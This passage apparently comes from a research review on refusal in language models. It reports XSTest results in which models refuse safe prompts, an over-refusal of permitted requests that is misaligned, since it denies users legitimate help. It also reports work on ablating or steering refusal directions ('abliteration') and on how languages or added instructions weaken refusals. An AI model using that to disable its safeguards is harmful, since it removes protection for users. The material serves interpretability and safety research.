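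Two other studies found structure within harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a research post that follows a model through its training, reports that directions for different kinds of harm share a structured space rather than converging on one direction. It also warns that a direction can look accurate on prompts similar to those used to find it because it picks up superficial wording. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) computed a subspace from many specific kinds of harm and found that steering along the subspace's dominant direction nearly eliminated harmfulness, with little loss of usefulness. A model's representation of harm can thus have several distinguishable parts and still include one direction with a large effect.

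A harmfulness direction computed from mixed prompts is an average over these parts, so its low cosine similarity with the refusal direction doesn't rule out a larger overlap for one kind of harm. If refusals of weapons requests depended mostly on a weapons-specific direction, an average over ten categories would contain only a small share of it.

### Swapping moral content between requests

Recognising harm is only part of what a model can represent about right and wrong. A request can also involve dishonesty, unfairness or a broken promise. Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of this moral content affects refusal, using interchange patching, which works like the single-direction patching in Makelov and colleagues' experiments but swaps a whole subspace. Writing x_A and x_B for the activations on two inputs, the edit to the first is

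x′ = x_A + P(x_B − x_A)

where P keeps only the component that lies in a chosen subspace. If the subspace is the whole space, x′ equals x_B. If it is smaller, only some of the differences between the inputs cross over.

Suppose x_A is (2, 1, 3), x_B is (5, 5, 3), and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projections onto it are 2 and 7, so a full swap raises the projection by 5. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (5, 1, 3), whose projection is 3.8, a rise of 1.8. The transfer is then 1.8/5, or 0.36, so the first coordinate carries 36 per cent of the effect. In the experiment, the network also processes the swapped information before the researcher measures the projection.

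Reblitz-Richardson built pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. The moral subspace came from contrasts between moral and neutral text. The experiment swapped the 1, 3, 8 or 16 leading directions of that subspace in OLMo-3-7B. It then measured the change along a refusal direction and along another direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments:

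| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Widening the subspace beyond three directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment but not on refusal. Random directions transferred almost nothing. Swapping a single harm direction transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on the model's perception of harm, not on the wider moral content it uses in its judgments.

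The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, 23 in the original run and 19 in a replication. The replication gave a similar curve for refusal but didn't retest judgment, because all the runs used the same set of pairs for judgment. The only interval reported for the difference between judgment and refusal is for a related measure. It runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, so the experiment hasn't established that refusal uses less moral content than judgment does. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to settle the question.

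The conclusion that refusal depends on harm also goes further than the results support. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the transfer, most of the difference that changed refusal lies along other directions, which the experiment doesn't identify. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the moral subspace and swapped the rest, refusal still moved about half as much as when the whole subspace was swapped. That effect was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so it is unclear whether moral content other than harm contributes.

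In single-layer ablations of OLMo-3, ablating the direction for moral judgment raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests. All 12 changes went from answering to refusing, while ablating random directions changed no decisions. This suggests that moral judgment affects refusal, and that something in it had been suppressing refusals of these 12 requests, but the ablation may instead have disturbed another feature close to refusal.

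### Different model families

The same method gave a different result in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama seems to settle on a refusal earlier than OLMo, so Reblitz-Richardson compared the two at layer 12 of 32. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B come from another run with only 19 pairs.

| Model | Transfer to refusal, harm direction only | Transfer to refusal, moral subspace | Transfer to moral judgment, moral subspace |
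| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B, main experiment | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | not reported | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | about 0.66 |

In Llama, moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected moral judgment, and the harm direction explained only part of the effect. A broader subspace of four harm directions didn't explain the rest. It captured 21 per cent of the moral content that drove refusal, slightly less than the 24 per cent captured by four directions built from positive and negative sentiment. The mixing of moral content with refusal may be why ablating refusal in Llama also weakens its moral judgment somewhat.

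The contrast between the two families depends partly on the layer. In OLMo, the gap between judgment and refusal was about 0.4 in the main experiment but only 0.1 at layer 12. The families differ more clearly in refusal itself, where the moral subspace transferred twice as much in Llama as in OLMo at the same depth. Qwen lies between them. Its refusals seem to depend on more than one harm direction, but 19 pairs are too few to show whether they depend on moral content as broadly as its judgments do.

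For GPT-OSS-20B, we have only a comparison of directions, not an interchange result. At the last token of the request, the cosine between its refusal and harm directions was 0.98, but Reblitz-Richardson dismisses this as nearly circular because overlapping sets of prompts produced both directions. Within the chain of thought, the cosine was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for moral content unrelated to harm. A third comparison, between harmfulness at the request and refusal further downstream, gave 0.16. Harm and refusal can therefore look almost identical or almost perpendicular in the same model, depending on the token and the prompts used to define each direction.

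The interchange figures all measure changes in projections, not in replies. This matters most for OLMo, which refused only about 17 per cent of these requests even at the highest of five levels of harmful intent. A change along its refusal direction may therefore have little effect on what it writes.

### The token before the reply

The last token of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues use, is the model's final chance to prepare its reply before writing. Reblitz-Richardson calls a template token at this point the decision token and finds that its activations vary along few dimensions. The participation ratio, which estimates the number of dimensions, was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B. In OLMo, it was 62.8 at the last token of the content.

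The small sample doesn't explain the gap. With 240 texts, the correction derived by Chun and colleagues raises the ratio from 14.7 to about 15.7 at OLMo's decision token, and from 62.8 to about 85 at its content token. A low ratio at the decision token is not surprising, since that token is the same for every prompt.

A ratio of 8 to 15 reflects everything that varies at that token, including preparation for replies that have nothing to do with refusing, so it is not the number of dimensions that refusal uses. Refusal may barely affect the ratio, because the refusal direction in OLMo is among the directions with the least variance.

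The low dimensionality affects how to interpret a cosine. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If the activations effectively vary along only 15, directions estimated from them overlap much more by chance. At the decision token, the refusal and moral-judgment directions had cosines of 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. In OLMo, 95 per cent of comparable random directions had cosines below 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson describes the low values as active separation, but unrelated directions in 15 dimensions would have a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 about three times in ten. The result rules out a strong overlap between refusing and judging at this token but shows little more.

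A model might learn to recognise harm long before it learns to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson used checkpoints released from throughout OLMo's training to look for refusal in the base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The base model's direction separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. This is about twice what most random directions with similar variance would reach, so Reblitz-Richardson calls the base model's direction a weak precursor. Across 13 late checkpoints, that direction settled into its final form, but its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

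Moral content changed much less. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.155 with a cosine of 0.999 for the moral subspace, but that figure compares two stages of the base model's own training. A fairer comparison is between the base model and the chat model, where the cosine for the moral subspace is 0.757, still far above 0.155. The measurement of refusal also uses a template token that a base model has probably learned little about, so part of the change in refusal may come from differences in how the two models represent that token. Even so, the numbers are consistent with a model learning much of what it knows about harm and morality from ordinary text, and later training adding most of the mechanism for refusing.

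### From detecting harm to writing a refusal

If harm and refusal are separate, some later computation must connect them. In OLMo, that connection is spread over many components. Each layer's attention output is the sum of contributions from several heads, which select information from earlier tokens in different ways. The head that contributed most along the refusal direction accounted for 11.7 per cent of the attention effect, the top ten for 45 per cent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. None of the top ten simply copied the harm direction. MLPs supplied 38 per cent of the total written along the refusal direction at the decision token. Refusal could therefore lie along a single direction even though many components produce it.

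The connection forms at different depths in different models. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1, swapping in harmful content raised the projection onto the refusal direction, but swapping it out had no clear effect. At layers 8, 12 and 14, swapping it out did lower the projection. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal is fixed in Llama before layer 16, so swapping in a harmless request at that point can't undo it. In OLMo, removing harmful content at layer 16 also lowered the projection. GPT-OSS can switch between refusing and complying even later, during its reasoning. Inserting reasoning that the request was harmful made it refuse all seven harmless requests tested, and inserting reasoning that the request was harmless reversed 6 of 10 refusals, or 5 of 10 on a second attempt.

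Models refuse less reliably in some languages, where the connection between recognising harm and refusing is weak. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in the ten languages most common on the web, and 43.9 per cent in six of the least common, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent, and Gemma's from 94.5 to 70.3 per cent.

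Yet a direction computed from the ten common languages also separated harmful from harmless prompts in less common ones. In most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a higher projection onto this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time. But harmful prompts had lower projections overall in the less common languages, so a threshold that suits English would miss many of them, even though they mostly rank above harmless prompts. Adjusting the threshold using only one or two labelled examples of each kind often improved the classification considerably. Adding more of the direction also restored many refusals, though the less common languages needed a larger amount.

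Wang and colleagues attributed such failures to a weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues show that this explanation is incomplete, because a usable signal often remains when the model fails to refuse. But the direction they call harmfulness comes from the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues find refusal, and ablating it stops most refusals. The remaining signal could therefore be a refusal signal too weak to reach its threshold. The model also failed to refuse some requests no matter how much of the direction the researchers added, so a shifted threshold can't explain every failure.

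Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measured harmfulness and refusal at different points, taking the harmfulness direction from the input and the refusal direction from the point in the output where the model gives its verdict.

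Halfway through the network, the harmfulness directions for different languages were nearly parallel, with cosines of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The difference between refusing and complying grew from layer to layer, though activations generally get longer with depth, which exaggerates that growth.

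A harm signal didn't turn into a refusal in one pass through the network. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 raised the probability of a refusing word, as estimated from that layer's activation, more than fivefold. Four layers later the probability was less than twice its normal value, and at the output it was below normal. Adding the direction at several layers in the same pass didn't raise the probability at the output either.

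When Kompella and Mahajan added the direction again at every generated token, the model refused 65 per cent of harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4 per cent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13 per cent of the harmful cases. They conclude that the model builds a refusal as it generates its output instead of deriving it from the prompt. The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because one measured the probability of a word and the other judged whole replies. Repeating an edit at every token also adds far more in total. But the result agrees with Yang, Meier and colleagues' finding that steering another reasoning model worked best when the model could rewrite its chain of thought.

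Steering with the refusal direction hardly worked in Sarvam-30B, with at most one success in five attempts. In this model, the direction may reflect a refusal already under way more than it starts one. Kompella and Mahajan traced the final step to the last layer, where the experts push towards refusal and attention pushes against it with similar force. Halving that attention output made the model refuse 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency, while doubling the experts' output badly damaged the text. The experts most associated with harm overlapped between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last one, which could explain why a shared harm signal leads to uneven refusals across languages. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar pair of opposing components, but it doesn't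 reason before answering, so this result can't confirm that refusal has to build up over many tokens.

### How separable harm and refusal are

Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, because in one of their experiments the two directions have different effects. This evidence is limited to the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models they tested. Sarvam-30B shows a similar separation, but its refusal direction has little causal effect. In OLMo-3, refusal appears to depend more on harm than on other moral content, but the comparison is statistically inconclusive. Llama-3.1-8B is the main exception, since broad moral content affects its refusals and its reply inversion result failed a control. The evidence from GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational.

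Harm and refusal are causally linked even where their directions are nearly perpendicular. Adding a harmfulness direction causes refusals in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Sarvam-30B, so a change to how a model represents harm will usually change what it refuses. Refusal seems to have a weaker effect on how a model represents harm, at least in the models that passed the reply inversion test. The two are also not fully separate within a layer. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that the subspaces for refusal, harm and instructions in Qwen3-1.7B contain partly overlapping information. It also reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request can make several kinds of model refuse less. In most of these models, recognising harm and refusing are best regarded as two stages of one process, and other features of the prompt can interfere between them.

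## How much of a measured refusal direction is topic or wording?

Researchers estimate a refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, but the two sets differ in more than harm and refusal. Harmful prompts ask about weapons, hacking or fraud, while harmless ones ask about cooking, travel or mathematics. The sets can also differ in vocabulary, grammar and length. A difference in means includes all of these contrasts, each in proportion to its size.

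### A worked example

Suppose an activation is the sum of three features, whose directions r (refusal), h (harm) and t (topic) are perpendicular and have length one:

x = f₁r + f₂h + f₃t

Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives

d = (gap in f₁)r + (gap in f₂)h + (gap in f₃)t

If the sets differ by 1 unit of refusal, 1 of harm and 2 of topic, d is (1, 1, 2), with length √6, or about 2.45. Its cosine with refusal is 1/2.45, or 0.41, and its cosine with topic is 0.82. Choosing harmless prompts on the same topics removes the topic gap, which leaves (1, 1, 0) and raises the cosine with refusal to 0.71. Matching harm as well, by comparing refused requests with equally harmful ones that the model answers, leaves (1, 0, 0) and a cosine of 1. Collecting more prompts of the original kinds would not remove the topic gap, because it is systematic.

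A direction that is mostly topic can still pass the usual ablation test. A typical harmful prompt, measured from the harmless average, lies at (1, 1, 2), exactly along d, so ablating d removes its whole refusal component. The same ablation removes only a third of that component from a harmful prompt on another topic, at (1, 1, 0). It also lowers refusal and harm from 0 to −0.67 for a harmless prompt on the original topic, at (0, 0, 2). A test on new harmful prompts about the same topics would reveal neither problem.

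Researchers have found such mixtures in other settings. In image generation, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) shows that an "age" direction also changes a person's gender if most of the old people in the prompts are men. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures the problem in text for ten concepts from a steering benchmark. When about 90 per cent of the examples came from one cluster of topics, a vector computed from average activations had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 when the topics were balanced. Subtracting the vector's component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so that component explains essentially the whole loss.

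The model's answer can also be a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that succeeded on one kind of reasoning problem almost only when they gave the label "contradiction", so the difference between successes and failures should mostly capture a preference for that label. Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction may similarly capture a preference for words of refusal.

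### If the features do not simply add

The worked example assumes that the features add and that their directions are separate. If the directions overlap, cosines become hard to interpret. Suppose refusal and topic have a cosine of 0.5, and the gaps are still 1, 1 and 2. The cosine between d and refusal is then 0.71 both before and after the topics are matched, even though matching removes a large topic component. Subtracting the topic direction instead would also remove the part of refusal that lies along it.

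If the features interact, matching may not isolate refusal. A model might represent refusals of weapons requests along r + w₁ and refusals of fraud requests along r + w₂, where each w is specific to its topic. Suppose r and the w's all have length one and are perpendicular to one another. With harm and topic matched, weapons prompts would then give r + w₁, whose cosine with r is 0.71. Averaging over four such topics raises the cosine to 0.89. But the w components are part of how this model represents refusal, so removing them would make the direction less dependent on topic but also leave out part of that representation.

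Refused and answered requests are harder to match on harm than on topic. A model's probability of refusing depends on the prompt, so a request it usually refuses must differ in some way from one it usually answers. If the two are equally harmful, the measured refusal direction includes whatever other difference led the model to answer one of them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* contains data that test the additive assumption. In Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues compared refused with answered requests separately among harmful and harmless requests. In the additive model, both comparisons give (1, 0, 0), so the two directions should be parallel, but the average cosine between them was only 0.28. Repeated estimates of the same direction had cosines of 0.86 for harmful requests and 0.77 for harmless ones, so sampling error explains only a small part of the gap. Either refusal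 and harm interact, or the two comparisons pick up different confounds. For example, alarming words may cause many of the refusals of harmless requests, while the harmful requests that the model answers may be unusually indirect.

### Topic and the reason for refusing

Joad and colleagues also tested whether topic explains why their 11 sets of prompts gave different refusal directions. They had a language model label the topic of every prompt that a model should refuse, without telling it which set the prompt came from, and grouped the labels into 18 domains. The largest, violence and weapons, accounted for 12 per cent of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health each appeared in ten. The researchers conclude that topic alone cannot explain the differences between the directions.

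This shows that the sets overlap in topic, but a difference in means depends on each topic's share of each set. If weapons made up 40 per cent of one set and 5 per cent of another, the averages would still differ by 35 per cent of the topic's vector. The labels also don't cover the harmless prompts. Any topic gap between the shared harmless pool and the other prompts would become part of ten of the directions and make them look more alike.

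A second control held the topic fixed and changed the reason for refusing. The researchers took the 32 prompts behind a direction and had a language model rewrite each one on the same subject, so that it invited a different kind of refusal. They then computed a new direction, steered Gemma along it on 50 harmful prompts, and counted the replies that gave the new reason:

| Original reason | New reason | Replies giving the new reason, no steering | Replies giving the new reason, steered |
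| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Missing capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety | Missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety | Unsupported medium, such as audio | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information | Safety | 26 | 33 |
| Missing capability | Safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported medium | Safety | 26 | 30 |

In one example, the unedited model declined to describe human taxidermy because it is illegal. When the model was steered along the direction computed from safety prompts rewritten as capability requests, it replied that an AI can't perform taxidermy.

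Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing rather than the topic. The first row of the table supports this, but the other rows are weaker evidence. The gains in the last three rows are only four to seven replies out of 50, and chance could explain any one of them. The researchers suggest that two rewritings failed because an obviously harmful request still draws a safety refusal. That can't be the full explanation, because the first and third rows had the same target reason and the same harmful prompts, yet only one succeeded.

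The experiment also compares the new direction with the unsteered model, but isolating the effect of the rewriting would require comparing it with the original direction. In the earlier steering test, the original missing-capability directions produced the intended reason in every reply, whereas the direction from the rewritten prompts did so in 26 of 50. Topic may account for part of that shortfall, or the rewritten prompts may have been poor examples of capability requests. The experiment shows that the reason for refusing can affect a direction when the topic stays the same, but it does not measure how much topic contributes.

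### Harmless prompts on the same topics

*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found no working refusal direction when the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones. In the additive model, matching the topics should have given a cleaner refusal direction.

Petrov argues that most of the original difference came from topic, so the matched difference was about a tenth as long and too small to have an effect. Directional ablation, as defined earlier, uses a vector of length one, so length alone should not matter. But a shorter difference is harder to estimate. If the random variation between prompts stays the same, the relative error is ten times as large, and the estimated direction may be wrong.

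Another possibility is that the model's activations on the matched harmless prompts already contain some of the refusal signal. Models sometimes refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and even when a model answers one, its activations may be partway towards refusal. Subtracting those activations would then remove some of the refusal signal along with the topic.

Another possible explanation is that topic helps cause refusal. If later layers respond partly to the subject of a request, the topic component of an unmatched direction helps cause refusal, and matching removes that component. This would be evidence for an entangled code, whereas we could infer little about how the model stores refusal from a noisy estimate or a cancelled refusal signal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It used ten test prompts and one 2-billion-parameter model, most of whose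 layers don't use standard attention, and Petrov leaves open whether the result holds in ordinary transformers.

Topic matching sometimes works. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) turned 588 harmful prompts into speech and paired each with a harmless prompt from the same domain, such as a question about how security teams contain malware. Their refusal score compares Qwen2.5-Omni's preference for opening words such as "Sorry" with its preference for words such as "Sure". Ablating the matched direction at one middle layer lowered this score by 7.10 on kinds of harm they had not used to estimate the direction. Ablating random directions changed it by at most 0.02.

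The matched pairs still differed in form, because the harmful prompts used natural wording and the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee replaced the templates with naturally worded safe prompts from XSTest, the drop shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. The form of the prompts may therefore account for up to three quarters of the original effect. The share could be smaller, because XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words that can move a model towards refusing, and because they were no longer matched to the harmful prompts by topic.

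### Alarming words and harmful intent

*XSTest* separates the wording of a request from its intent. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including prompts that use words with two meanings ("kill a Python process") or figures of speech, and prompts about historical events or violence in video games. Small edits turn these into 200 unsafe prompts, such as one about killing a person. A model that responds only to the word "kill" will treat both versions alike. In 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 that placed violence or crime in a safe context. GPT-4 fully refused about 6 per cent of the safe prompts.

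Comparing XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts cancels much of the alarming vocabulary, but the edits between them can change the topic, for example from computing to violence. The suite also lacks harmful and harmless requests in plain language, which are needed to measure the effect of wording at a fixed level of harm. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested all four combinations of harm and wording and found that refusal depended mainly on harm and secondarily on wording.

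Individual words can still matter a great deal for harmless requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, combined each of 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had an alarming word and a neutral one of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden", which the researchers added to the end of the prompt. They subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the alarming one and split the result into four parts:

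D(prompt, word) = common part + prompt part + word part + interaction

If the effects of the word and the prompt simply added, D would be the same for every prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, the common part accounted for 30 per cent of D's squared length, the word part for 15, the prompt part for 32 and the interaction for 23. The last two total 55 per cent, so more than half of the effect of an alarming word depended on the prompt around it, and the effects were clearly not additive.

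The common part still influences refusal. When Zhang and colleagues added some of it to the activations of 256 harmless prompts, refusals rose by 6 percentage points. Alarming vocabulary alone can thus produce a direction that passes the steering test for refusal. A separate experiment used harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. Adding one of the ten most alarming words to these prompts raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding a neutral word. But in nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so the word had changed the request's apparent meaning as well as its wording.

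Replacing a word avoids most of this problem. The researchers took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Language models rather than people checked that the synonyms kept the meaning.

Refusal also depends on a request's grammatical form. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) phrased the same requests as commands, questions and other forms. The form affected whether 16 open models refused harmful requests, although in the models they probed, a classifier could read harm from the activations about equally well in every form. When they strengthened a latent for commands in Gemma-2-2B, the model refused every harmful non-command it had previously answered, but only 49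 to 66 per cent of similar-sounding harmless ones. They interpret this as evidence that refusal requires both harm and a command. The same pattern would appear if the model simply added the two signals and refused above a threshold, because harmful requests start closer to the threshold. Commands dominated the public training datasets that they examined, and training on more varied forms greatly reduced the dependence on form.

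### Controls for a direction called "refusal"

The two sets of prompts should have similar proportions of the same topics, grammatical forms and alarming words, and they should cover many topics so that the peculiarities of each average out. To separate refusal from harm, researchers also need requests that the model wrongly answers or wrongly refuses, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. If researchers can't match a feature across the two sets, they can estimate its direction separately and subtract it, but this may also remove part of refusal.

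A refusal direction has to be estimated reliably, but reliability is weak evidence of what the direction represents. Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in half and found a reliability of 0.99 for OLMo-3's refusal direction. A topic direction could be just as reliable. A better check is to compute the difference in means between two sets of harmless prompts that differ in topic or form. If ablating or adding that direction changes refusal as much as the supposed refusal direction does, the effect doesn't depend on harm or refusal.

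Random directions used as a baseline also need to vary as real activations do. For OLMo-3, the chance cosine was 0.012 when all directions were equally likely, but it reached about 0.07 when the random directions had realistic variance. A positive control tests whether the measurement can detect an overlap that should exist. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of one moral direction lay in the space of the others at the token just before OLMo's reply. This overlap was 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 that random directions could reach, so a low overlap between refusal and moral content at that token would be uninformative.

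The direction should also change actual replies on topics and phrasings that were not used to estimate it. Foo and Lee found that ablation lowered the refusal score by similar amounts in four audio models, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from none to three quarters. A direction that reliably changes replies may still represent harm rather than refusal, and a test like Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion can check this. If the direction affects refusals of dangerous requests but not refusals due to missing information, "safety refusal" is a more accurate name.

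## What is mixed selectivity in the brain?

The idea that refusal might be a population code comes from research on animal brains, where many neurons do not seem to stand for any one thing. Researchers usually describe a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of electrical pulses it produces per second. A neuron is selective for a variable, such as an object's colour or the animal's current task, if its firing rate changes with that variable. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) recount in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* that researchers long assumed each neuron had one definable function. This assumption worked well in the early visual cortex but poorly in areas that combine information from several sources.

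Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that many neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning that they do several jobs and behave differently in different contexts. Their argument draws on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in following rules and making decisions. When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40 per cent of randomly sampled neurons in this region take part. If each neuron could do only one job, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks.

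### Two variables and three kinds of neuron

Suppose an experiment varies two features of an object, such as its colour (A) and shape (B), each coded as 0 or 1. A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to only one of them. It has linear mixed selectivity if its response is a weighted sum of the two, such as A + B, so that changing A has the same effect whatever B is. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if the effect of A depends on B. For example, a neuron whose response is the product AB fires only when both variables are 1.

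| A | B | Sum neuron, A + B | Product neuron, AB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In a population of three neurons, suppose one responds to A, one to B and one to the sum of A and B. Their activity in the four conditions is (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). These points lie in a plane because the third neuron's activity always equals the total of the other two.

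This limits what other neurons can do with the activity. In the simplest model, a neuron that receives these signals multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a linear readout divides the four conditions into "yes" and "no". With this population, it can make 14 of the 16 (2⁴) possible divisions. The two it cannot make are "exactly one of A and B", known as exclusive or (XOR), and the opposite, "both or neither".

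To see why, let a and b be the total weights on A and B, and θ the threshold. A readout for "exactly one" would need

a > θ, b > θ, 0 ≤ θ and a + b ≤ θ

The first two conditions give a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so a + b > θ, which contradicts the last condition. The sum neuron doesn't help, because any weight on it only adds the same amount to a and b.

Now replace the sum neuron with a product neuron. The points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which no longer fit in a plane. The readout A + B − 2AB equals 1 when exactly one variable is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 solves the problem. In fact all 16 divisions are now possible. In the expression

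c + aA + bB + pAB

one can choose c to set the value when both variables are 0, a and b to set the values when only one is 1, and p to set the value when both are.

Nonlinear mixing does not guarantee this flexibility. If every neuron computed A + B − 2AB, each would have nonlinear mixed selectivity, but the four combinations of A and B would produce only two different patterns of activity. A readout could detect only whether exactly one of A and B was present. High dimensionality requires neurons that mix the variables in different ways. It does not require superposition, because neurons can do this without there being more features than neurons.

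### Monkeys remembering two objects

In 2013, Fusi, Miller, Rigotti and colleagues published the main test of this idea, using recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In recognition blocks, it then saw a second sequence and released a bar if the sequence matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. There were 24 conditions, given four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second, and two tasks.

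Many neurons responded to combinations of these variables. One fired when a particular object came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after one particular first object.

The researchers measured dimensionality by counting the yes/no divisions that a linear readout could make. With 24 conditions, there are 2²⁴, or almost 17 million. They estimated how many of these a linear classifier could learn from some trials and reproduce on others, and computed

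d = log₂(number of divisions the classifier can make)

The largest possible d is therefore 24. The value of d includes the readout's adjustable threshold as well as the dimensions of the activity, so four points in three-dimensional space have a d of 4.

During the delay after the second object, d came close to its maximum of 24. In a simulated population of pure neurons with the same amount of noise, d stayed below 8. This is about what one would expect, because the four possible first objects can contribute three dimensions, the second object another three and the task one, and the threshold brings the total to 8. Any dimensions beyond these 8 can come only from neurons that respond to combinations.

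The figure of 24 is partly extrapolated. The researchers assembled the population from neurons recorded at different times. To estimate d for larger populations, they created extra neurons by swapping the object labels in real recordings, after checking that this did not add artificial dimensions. Dimensionality would also be high if each neuron responded to a single condition, but they ruled this out because the real neurons responded to too many conditions.

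A further analysis showed that a variable could still be decoded from the population after it had been removed from every neuron's average response. The researchers added noise that made each neuron's average firing rate the same in both tasks but preserved differences between individual conditions. Late in the trial, a classifier could still identify which task the monkey was doing from the activity of the whole population.

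Dimensionality also fell when the monkeys made mistakes. Only the recall task, which has 12 conditions, produced enough errors to study. There, d was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a classifier could identify the two objects equally well on both kinds of trial, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten what they saw. Subtracting the nonlinear part of each neuron's response made the difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials negligible, while subtracting the linear part left a significant difference.

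This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the monkeys needed the nonlinear part to choose correctly. A lapse of attention, for example, could have caused both the mistake and the fall in dimensionality. The researchers suggest that activity unrelated to the task may have disrupted the nonlinear responses, which are more sensitive to it than pure ones.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar pattern in mice performing a navigation task in which the correct turn depended on the XOR of two visual cues. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the XOR on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, which makes a general loss of interest a less likely explanation, but this evidence is also correlational.

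### How mixed real populations are

A population of neurons with mixed selectivity can still be quite ordered. The neurons might fall into distinct groups, each with its own mixture of variables, and neuroscientists call such a population categorical. Or the mixtures might vary continuously across neurons, without distinct groups.

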